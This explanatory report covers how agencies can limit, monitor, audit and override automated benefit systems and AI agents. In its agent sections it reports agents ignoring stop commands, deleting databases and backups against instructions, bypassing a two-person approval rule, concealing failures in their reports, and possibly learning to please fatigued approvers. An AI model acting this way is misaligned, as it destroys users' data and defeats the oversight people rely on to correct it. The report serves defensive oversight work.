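The investigators did better, though perhaps partly because they received different cases, but they still wrongly confirmed fraud in almost half of theirs. So an assessor can't assume that adding a person removes most of the errors. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data often left the system without information it needed to decide about fraud.

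The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A study that checked only whether the overpayments were real might therefore have found the system fairly accurate. Before launch, Michigan needed to estimate how often a mismatch in the records meant fraud rather than a mistake, and what a false accusation does to someone who has just lost a job. Appeals were also slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, and a later settlement added $20 million after a wait of nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

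**Childcare benefits.** Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A parent who couldn't document €500 might owe more than €10,000. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The courts had upheld the practice for years.

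The machine-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. But many families came under suspicion because officials investigated all the customers of a childcare agency at once. Better predictions would not have helped a family that owed €10,000 because of a missing receipt.

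The authority could have estimated the severity of such an error without statistics, by calculating what one family with a small gap would owe and comparing that with its income. Again, repayment could not reverse the worst effects. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020, although the count doesn't show how many of those placements the debts caused.

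### When an agent's action can't be undone

Agents have a much shorter public record than benefit systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases and sorts them into 12 kinds of failure, such as crossing the boundary of the task or failing to stop on command. In 453 incidents a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and in 242 the agent led the work. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but their form changed with autonomy. When a person was involved at every step, the failure was usually a wrong output that someone could still correct, whereas an agent acting alone had often already changed a file, an account or another person's affairs.

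A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to delete her emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

In another case, the loss fell on someone who had nothing to do with the agent. While testing what a booking system allowed, the agent removed that person from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

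An assessor can use the collection to find failures the team hasn't thought of and to judge how bad they can get, but not to estimate how often they happen. The databases contain what journalists and users reported, and nobody knows how many agent runs went well. The collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in it. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases.

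Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent is allowed to do, because an undo button is useless once the agent has destroyed the backup. The deployer therefore has to address reversibility before launch.

### Setting limits in advance

An expected loss is an average, so it can make a rare disaster look small. The corrupted tax file, for example, could stop support for 2,000 households in one night. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a year and the households wait four months for a correction, they would lose $4.8 million in total, but the expected loss is only $240,000 a year. The agency can limit how many households the system cuts off before someone steps in, even though it can't do much about the average loss from an event that has never happened.

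A limit on volume does this directly. The system makes 30,000 reductions and stops a year, or about 120 on each of 250 working nights. If the agency caps them at 200 a night, the corrupted file hits 200 households, and the other 1,800 keep their money until an official has looked at the list. The largest possible number of wrong stops is then:

nightly cap × nights until someone notices

A cap of 200 a night over three nights gives 600 households. The agency can also start from the number it is willing to accept and work backwards to the cap.

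The cap costs the agency money on busy nights, when it delays correct decisions. If 50 households each keep a $600 monthly payment for one day too long, the agency overpays by about $1,000, which is a small cost compared with even one eviction.

Value limits suit agents that handle money, but they need to cover the total paid as well as each payment. An agent that may refund up to $100 at a time can still pay out $50,000 in 500 refunds. The deployer should set a daily limit on the total, and a limit per customer if someone might trick the agent into paying the same person repeatedly.

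The starting limit for irreversible actions should be zero, with each one requiring individual approval, as in the action list for the shared drive. The email agent could have moved messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. If its owner had insisted on permanent deletion, a limit of 20 messages per run would have saved about 90% of what she lost.

Counting actions isn't enough when one action can destroy everything. In another of the 695 incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. It used an access key that the company had issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed deletion. A cap of one deletion a day might not have helped. The company needed a key that didn't allow deletion and a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

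Like permissions, these limits have to be enforced technically. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had told it not to change anything. At Amazon, an agent inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. An agent therefore needs its own account, with the limits set on that account.

The agency should also decide before launch who may raise a limit and on what evidence, because a team whose system has run for a month without apparent problems will want to raise it. The Australian department started with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and moved to full automation that September. Checking those first cases against payslips could have shown how many debts the averaging had inflated, and the department could have made expansion depend on the result.

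## Finding wrong decisions after launch

The rent-support system reduces or stops support about 2,500 times a month. At the 3 per cent error rate that officials found in their sample, about 75 of those decisions are wrong, and nobody at the agency sees them happen. The software gives no error message because it has run as programmed.

An agency can also mistake silence for proof that a decision was right. In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, tested a scheme that used flight records to find parents who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and sent them letters asking for evidence that they lived in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply, and judged 61 per cent of the cases ineligible. That figure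 may include eligible parents who never opened the letter.

A fault can last for years. In 2022 Australia changed the law so that a person had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their income support, but nobody updated the computer system, iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. The system automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says department staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about the problem in November 2024, and a welfare organisation raised its own concerns nine days later.

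If the rent-support agency corrected each error within one month instead of four, households would lose $540,000 a year instead of $2.16 million. If three of the four months pass before anyone notices the error, the agency cannot achieve that full reduction without detecting errors sooner. It should therefore record when the system made each wrong decision, when someone first suspected it, when an official confirmed it and when the household got its money. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstating payments.

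### What the log has to hold

A log doesn't find errors by itself, but the other methods depend on it. For each decision, the rent-support log should contain:

- the input data exactly as the software received them
- the version of the software, rules and thresholds in use
- the result, with the score or reason behind it
- what happened next, such as a stopped payment or a letter, and when
- anything a person did to the case, including later corrections

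The agency needs its own copy of the inputs because records change. If an employer corrects a tenant's wages in the tax record a month later, an auditor who sees only the corrected record can't tell why the software stopped the payment. The version number lets the agency find every household that a faulty release affected. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* suggests also recording who changed the system, on what authority and why.

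A log is of little use if nobody can search it. In 2025 HMRC sent some Child Benefit claimants a longer letter, but it couldn't tell auditors how many had received the letter because the data were hard to extract.

The deployer should have the file server or payment system record each of an agent's actions, rather than rely on the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*, an addendum on agents, tells agencies to monitor individual agents continuously. It suggests following the sequence of actions and checking, for example, that an agent barred from deleting emails doesn't delete any.

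*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full record of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The rent-support log should therefore show which official had each of the 10,000 referred cases and which documents they opened.

The log is cheap to store, but it holds a second copy of every tenant's income and family details, so the agency has to restrict who can read it.

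### Random audits

Suppose a software update introduces a new kind of fault, and officials check a random sample of that month's 2,500 reductions and stops. The chance that the sample includes at least one case with the fault is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of decisions with the fault and n is the number of cases checked.

| Cases checked | Fault in 5% of decisions: at least one found | Fault in 1%: at least one found | Fault in 1%: two or more found |
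|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 26% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% | 80% |

The last column matters because officials may dismiss a single odd case as a one-off.

If a careful check takes an hour, checking 50 cases a month takes about a third of one official's time, and checking 299 takes two full-time officials. At 50 a month, the agency needs six months to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault that affects 1 per cent of cases. By then the fault has affected 150 households, compared with 25 if the agency checks 299 cases in the first month.

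The agency can get most of the benefit with fewer checks by concentrating them when a fault is most likely. If officials check every payment reduced or stopped in the three nights after an update, about 360 cases, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding the fault that affects 1 per cent of cases within days. They would still miss a fault that appears only on certain dates, for example when two four-weekly wages fall in the same month, so the monthly sample of 50 has to continue.

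When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks in March 2026 after serious problems, it opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first and checked the quality of every one. It raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April and later told Parliament that the scheme had moved to a controlled version of normal operation.

Random audits can find errors that nobody suspected or complained about, and they are the only method here that gives an error rate. But they can't find a mistake that the reviewers share. The Australian cancellations went ahead without the human decision that the new law required. A reviewer who checked them against that law could have found the fault from a single case, but one using the old manual could have missed it however many they checked.

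An audit also helps few households directly. A sample of 299 will contain about nine of the month's 75 wrong decisions. To reach the other 66 households, officials have to work out what caused the nine errors and search the log for similar cases.

### Targeted audits

In a targeted audit, officials choose the cases they think are most likely to be wrong. In the earlier sample, the error rate was 24 per cent among tenants paid every four weeks. If that fault is still there, officials who check 50 of these tenants' cases will find about 12 errors, compared with one or two in 50 cases chosen at random. At an hour per case, that is about four hours per error instead of 33.

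Other good targets are the largest reductions, cases that only just crossed a threshold, and households whose letters came back undelivered. But the agency can't use the results to estimate its overall error rate, because it picked the cases for being suspicious. A targeted audit also misses any fault in a group that nobody thought to check. An agency that can do 100 checks a month might split them equally between the two kinds of audit.

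### Drift and anomaly alarms

An anomaly alarm alerts staff when a number moves outside its usual range. The rent-support system reduces or stops about 120 payments a night. If that number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 11 (the square root of 120). The agency could set the alarm at 153, three standard deviations above the average.

The corrupted tax file described earlier, with its 2,000 wrong stops, would set off this alarm the same night. If the software holds the whole batch until an official reviews it, no household loses money.

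Smaller faults are much harder to see. A fault that causes 5 per cent more reductions and stops adds six a night, which is well within normal variation. Over a month it adds 125 to the usual 2,500, or 2.5 standard deviations, and someone might notice. A 1 per cent fault adds only 25 a month. Real totals also vary more than chance alone would suggest, because wages and family circumstances change with the seasons.

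The share of cases a system flags can also stay steady when the data behind it changes greatly. When HMRC expanded its Child Benefit scheme in August 2025, the flight data covered possible absences over five years instead of the 12 months used in the test. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC hadn't planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants flagged had stayed about the same. An automatic check of the dates in each incoming file could have caught the change on the first day.

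Alarms take few resources to run once they are set up, and they are the fastest way to find sudden, large faults. They can also detect changes in incoming data. But they won't detect a change in the law, because the data and the totals may look the same as before. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* suggests also checking whether some groups are not using the system at all, which a total for all users would not show.

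### Comparing the system with a second one

An agency can also find errors by having a second program decide the same cases and asking officials to examine those where the results differ. After an update, the previous version can serve as the second program. If the update should have changed 200 of the month's 2,500 results but 240 changed, officials have at least 40 to explain. The comparison covers every case, so it can find even a fault that affects a single household. It takes some computing time and a few days' work, and it can't find faults that both versions share, such as the mishandling of four-weekly pay.

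An independent source of data can reveal older faults. In its 2024 test, HMRC checked payroll records before suspending anyone's Child Benefit, and excluded claimants who clearly still worked in the UK. It removed this step for the 2025 rollout because the temporary staff it had to use lacked the experience to do it. By October it had suspended 23,794 payments. HMRC says that staff, not software, made these decisions, but they suspended each payment before asking the claimant for evidence.

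HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. It eventually confirmed 59 per cent of the claimants, about 14,000 people, as eligible. This second data source, the payroll records, therefore identified a little under 40 per cent of the eligible claimants. It could not find the self-employed, for instance, because they aren't in them.

A second AI model is a weaker check if it is likely to make the same mistakes, as the four models in the simulated bank did.

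### Complaints and appeals

If one in five wronged households appeals, the agency hears about only 15 of the month's 75 wrong decisions. Even if all 15 appeals succeed, an agency that counts only successful appeals will put its error rate at 0.6 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

Michigan's review of unemployment fraud findings shows how large the hidden part can be: the state reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

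The number of appeals can also change while the error rate stays the same. If the agency makes its form longer, fewer tenants will finish it, and the system will seem to have improved. In HMRC's 2025 rollout, claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, up from six pages in the test.

HMRC had stopped paying Child Benefit to thousands of eligible parents, but total complaints about the benefit did not rise that autumn. The number of calls staff handled did rise, from the equivalent of 4 per cent of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13 per cent two weeks later. HMRC's complaints figure covered all Child Benefit claims, so a problem with one scheme was hard to see. An agency should therefore monitor calls as well as formal complaints, and count both separately for each system.

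Appeals are much better for finding the causes of errors than for counting them. A fault in 1 per cent of decisions affects 25 households a month. If each household has a one-in-five chance of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal is 99.6 per cent (1 − 0.8²⁵). A random sample of 50 decisions has a 39.5 per cent chance of including the fault. But if the fault affects people who rarely appeal, with a one-in-fifty chance each, the chance of at least one appeal falls to 40 per cent.

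When an appeal shows that the software was wrong, the official handling it has to find out why and look for other households with the same problem. This adds perhaps an hour to work the agency has to do anyway. An official who just restores the payment and closes the file helps only one household. Appeals also arrive late and rarely reveal overpayments.

### Setting thresholds and choosing who gets the alarm

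The agency should decide before launch which results will start an investigation. It expects one or two errors in a random sample of 50 in a normal month, so a threshold of one would cause frequent false alarms. The table compares two higher thresholds when a new fault raises the error rate from 3 to 8 per cent.

| Errors in 50 cases that start an investigation | False alarms at the usual 3% | Chance of an alarm in the first month at 8% |
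|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | About one every 16 months | 57% |
| 5 or more | About one every 5 years | 37% |

Both figures in the last column are well below the 92 per cent chance that the sample contains the new fault. A simple count doesn't distinguish errors caused by the new fault from other errors. The agency therefore needs a second rule requiring officials to investigate any error whose cause isn't on a list of known faults, even if they find only one such error.

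Alarms on nightly totals need stricter thresholds because the agency will watch many numbers at once. If it watches 40 numbers on 250 nights a year and sets each alarm at two standard deviations above the average, chance alone will cause about 230 false alarms a year, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. Setting them at three standard deviations will reduce the false alarms to about 14 a year.

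HMRC's call figures suggest how much a threshold can help. A rule to pause when calls passed 12 per cent of open enquiries would have stopped HMRC after the week of 29 September. Instead, HMRC became aware of the problem around mid-October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. From 6 October it opened about 14,600 more, nearly all with an immediate suspension. However, 12 per cent is easy to pick in hindsight. A threshold of 9 per cent would have set off an alarm in August, in a week when only 85 people called.

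Someone also has to act on an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three expert workshops held by the US standards institute NIST and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to do when an anomaly appeared. HMRC had no single senior official responsible for the Child Benefit scheme, and its internal auditors found that staff had made key decisions, including removing the payroll check, at too low a level.

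The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that an assessment name who monitors the system and who can stop it, and that agencies avoid giving one person too many of these roles. At the rent-support agency, the nightly alarm could go to a duty official who can hold the batch. The audit results could go to a senior official outside the project team, who must answer within five working days. Both officials need deputies. If nobody answers the nightly alarm, the software should keep paying the households in the batch.

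### What Canada, Australia and the EU require

| | Canada | Australia | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Outcomes, on a schedule | Chosen measures, at intervals set in the agency's plan | Providers collect and analyse performance data; deployers follow the provider's instructions |
| Logs | Departments document the system's decisions | Agencies configure audit logs, with suggested contents | The system records events automatically; providers and deployers keep logs for at least six months |
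| Complaints | Departments document them and act on the findings | Agencies provide ways to raise concerns | No specific duty in the articles on monitoring and logs |

The Canadian column is based on the 2024 draft of the amended directive. The older version required departments to monitor outcomes and document decisions. The draft also required them to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to correct the problems these reveal. The government makes a senior official responsible for all this, and departments must publish information on how effective the system is.

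The Australian technical standard is the most detailed of the three. Under Statement 38, agencies "must" test periodically after launch and monitor error rates and drift. But according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*, the Digital Transformation Agency only encourages agencies to apply the standard. The government's AI policy, by contrast, is binding. It requires a clear process for handling AI incidents and requires a senior executive or governance body to oversee the repairs.

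The EU divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its lifetime according to a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, three months before the rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so poor instructions can make this monitoring less effective.

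The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The provider of a rent-support system has to work out what its logs should contain.

None of the three sets an audit sample size or an error rate at which the agency must investigate. An agency could meet the monitoring duty with a sample of 50 and never find a fault that affects 25 households a month.

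The EU's six-month minimum for logs is also too short for rent support. The law says the period must suit the system's purpose, and some households won't discover an error until their next annual renewal. If the agency has deleted the log by then, it can't tell what data the software used or who else had the same problem. It should keep each log until at least the next renewal and the end of any appeal, unless data protection law requires earlier deletion.

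## Overriding, stopping and repairing

When the rent-support agency finds a wrong decision, it may need to change that decision, pause a class of decisions, shut the whole system down, or repair decisions that have already taken effect. An official may have the power to do one of these but not the others. For example, a caseworker who can restore one tenant's payment may have no way to stop the software from cutting off the next tenant for the same reason. The assessment should therefore assign each power to a named person, with a deputy.

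### Four powers

For the rent-support system, the assignment might look like this.

| Power | Who holds it | What that person needs to see | How fast | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one decision | The official on the case | Payslips, tenancy agreement, tax record, the system's reason | About 20 minutes a case | The household keeps its old payment |
| Pause a class of decisions | The duty official | Nightly totals for each type of decision | Before the night's batch takes effect | Households in that class keep their payments |
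| Shut the system down | A senior official outside the project team | Audit results and alarms | Within an hour | The agency extends all current support by a month |
| Repair past decisions | The head of a repair team with its own budget | The full decision log | Payments restart within days | Households in arrears get emergency payments |

Officials can use these powers only if they have authority, information, time, a working fallback and no reason to fear using them. The fallback needs the most planning. The system handles about 800 cases each working night, so ten nights offline would leave a backlog of about 8,000. Two officials spending 20 minutes on each case would need about nine months to clear it. The agency therefore has to extend support automatically. About 1,200 of those households would otherwise have had their support reduced or stopped, so at $600 each the extension could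 cost up to $720,000. Unless someone has approved that cost in advance, the senior official will hesitate to shut the system down.

Pausing one class of decisions creates much less work than stopping the whole system. Tenants paid every four weeks account for 5 per cent of the reductions and stops, or about six a night. If the duty official can pause those tenants' cases alone, a ten-night pause leaves 60 cases, which is 20 hours' work. An agency that could only stop the whole system would probably let the fault continue.

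An official who halts the system over a false alarm may still have made the right decision, and the agency should judge that decision by what the official could see at the time. The agency can also rehearse a shutdown by ordering one at night without warning and timing how long the software keeps making decisions after the order.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to rely too much on human oversight.

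| Mistaken assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for | A self-driving car reaches a road with damaged markings |
| The system will hand over unusual cases | It has no mechanism for doing so |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | People follow wrong suggestions |
| A decision with a human supervisor isn't automated | The supervisor accepts the output because a machine produced it |
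| Operators have the authority to decide | They fear the consequences of disagreeing |
| People and machines work better together | People slow the machine down, and its speed leaves them no time to think |
| Operators have usable means of override | The controls are slow or unclear, or managers forbid their use |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation makes a wrong result convincing |
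| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Subtle defects escape the reviewers |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
| Operators are able to do it | They are distracted, overloaded or out of practice |
| Operators have the right intentions | Their targets reward speed |

Poland's public employment service shows that an override can exist without being usable. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, and an assessor who tested only the software would have found that the override worked. But advisers had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

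Counting overrides by office is a useful check. If an office has made none in a year while similar offices have made dozens, the assessor should ask its staff why. The EDPS warns against blaming the operator when a system fails. Officials will approve the system's output if they expect to be blamed for a wrong override but not for a wrong approval.

### What Article 14 and Article 22 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, like Article 27, will apply from December 2027. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state through a "stop" button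 or similar means. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Article 14 covers changing a decision and shutting the system down. It doesn't mention pausing one class of decisions, and it doesn't require anyone to look for other people affected by the same fault.

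The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but as Gardhouse and colleagues read it, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put complex measures into practice. The Act could also be read more strictly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Under either reading, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

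Under Article 22 of the GDPR, if an organisation bases a solely automated decision on a contract or on consent, the affected person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes European guidelines under which the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision". If the organisation relies on a law instead, as a benefits agency probably would, that law has to contain suitable safeguards. Under either route, someone who never objects may get no review.

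### What experiments have found

Researchers test oversight by giving people outputs that the researchers know to be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

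Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency therefore can't judge how well its reviewers catch defects by asking them how confident they are.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair itself may account for part of the difference. Their alertness faded quickly. Immediately after a task with a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects, but when one correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. There were only 18 participants, but if the pattern is general, it is a serious problem for anyone reviewing a system that is right 97 per cent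 of the time.

Even experienced professionals can make more mistakes when an AI system's suggestions are wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

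The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice 38 times (7 per cent of assessments) and corrected their own mistake after right advice 29 times. But the 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled them. Time pressure didn't make the experts drop correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

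People can also ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by researchers mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

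The professionals overseeing the AI were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the discriminatory AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias on nationality. Participants followed neither system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

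The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An agency that requires a written reason for changing a result should therefore also require one for confirming it.

### When a reviewer adds something

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The mammogram experiment is a strong counterexample, since it found the bias in radiologists doing their ordinary work.

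A reviewer is most useful when they can get information the software doesn't have. An official who phones a tenant can learn why two wages arrived in one month. If the official sees only the tax record and the proposed result, they can do little more than repeat the calculation. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also thought their strength was judging an applicant's specific situation, but they wanted better guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

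Explanations help less reliably. The EDPS cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. It also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. An explanation that is easy to read may still give the reviewer no independent fact to check.

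Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. An agency can get that evidence by measuring how well its own reviewers perform.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Suppose the agency considers having officials review all 30,000 reductions and stops before they take effect. At 20 minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours a year, or five to six full-time officials. To find out what it would gain, the agency can plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the officials catch. The error rate after review is:

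e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer catches 40 per cent of wrong outputs and never changes a right one, the rate falls from 3 to 1.8 per cent:

0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018

With review, 540 wrong decisions a year remain instead of 900. But if the reviewer also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the right outputs, this adds 291 errors and brings the error rate back up to 2.8 per cent. If that share, f, is above about 1.2 per cent, the review adds more errors than it removes. Planted errors alone can't reveal this, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all of them. The agency also needs a second official to check a sample of the results that the reviewer changed.

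Fixing how the software treats four-weekly pay would also cut the error rate to 1.8 per cent, without requiring 10,000 hours of work every year. The agency should fix that fault first and then work out whether a review is still worthwhile.

Planted errors should resemble the real ones that audits have found, because reviewers will catch an absurd result much more easily than a plausible one. They should also be rare, because officials will be more alert than in their normal work if every fifth case is planted. If one case in 50 is planted, each official would see about 100 planted cases a year. An official who catches 20 of the first 50 has a measured rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 28 to 54 per cent. The error rate after review could then be from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent, again before counting correct outputs that officials wrongly change. The software must also block planted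 cases from reaching the payment system, or the test could stop someone's support.

Airport security already tests screeners with planted errors, as the EDPS describes. Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what matters. If officials' pay depends on the score, they will learn to recognise the planted errors.

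A second reviewer may help. If two officials each independently miss 60 per cent of wrong outputs, both will miss the same 36 per cent, and the error rate falls to about 1.1 per cent. The gain shrinks if they tend to overlook the same kinds of error, or if the second official sees what the first decided.

### How agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent's long series of actions gradually destroys the abilities needed to oversee it. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to watch the agent as it works. That person has more material than anyone can read, and so many requests to approve that they begin to approve them without thinking. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that used to keep the person's skills fresh. As a result, the overseer is less able to recognise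 a rare and serious error than they were on the first day.

The paper also hypothesizes that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, it may train the agent to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next overseers would then have even less to alert them to problems.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such tools are necessary, but say that no screen design gives a reviewer rest or practice. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The paper's reply is that nobody has yet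 demonstrated such agents, and that training on the preferences of exhausted reviewers is a poor way to get them.

There is still little direct evidence about agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with agents and how many defects they fixed. This result doesn't support the idea that practice makes people better overseers, but it doesn't show that practice makes them worse. A study would have to follow the same people for months to settle this.

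Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the underlying task without AI, and have no stake in getting the output approved. The deployer can also reduce the number of approval requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval, while Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. Reducing requests is safe only if someone can undo the actions that go ahead without approval.

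### What an agent can and can't undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always restore to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. Restoring the context can cause new damage. If the developer restores it to a point before the agent paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes. The examples below apply their scale to an office agent.

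| Class | Example | Default permission |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | List the files in a folder | Act alone |
| Restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Place an order that the supplier will cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Change who can open a folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Send a confidential file to a customer | Never act alone |

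An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a sent email, because the recipient may have read it.

Restoring even a perfect backup can destroy work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added someone else's edit afterward, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but a person had to decide when both had changed the same line. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work a rollback puts at risk.

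The pair also classified 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. A deployer should treat published labels as a starting point and test the undo procedure on its own systems.

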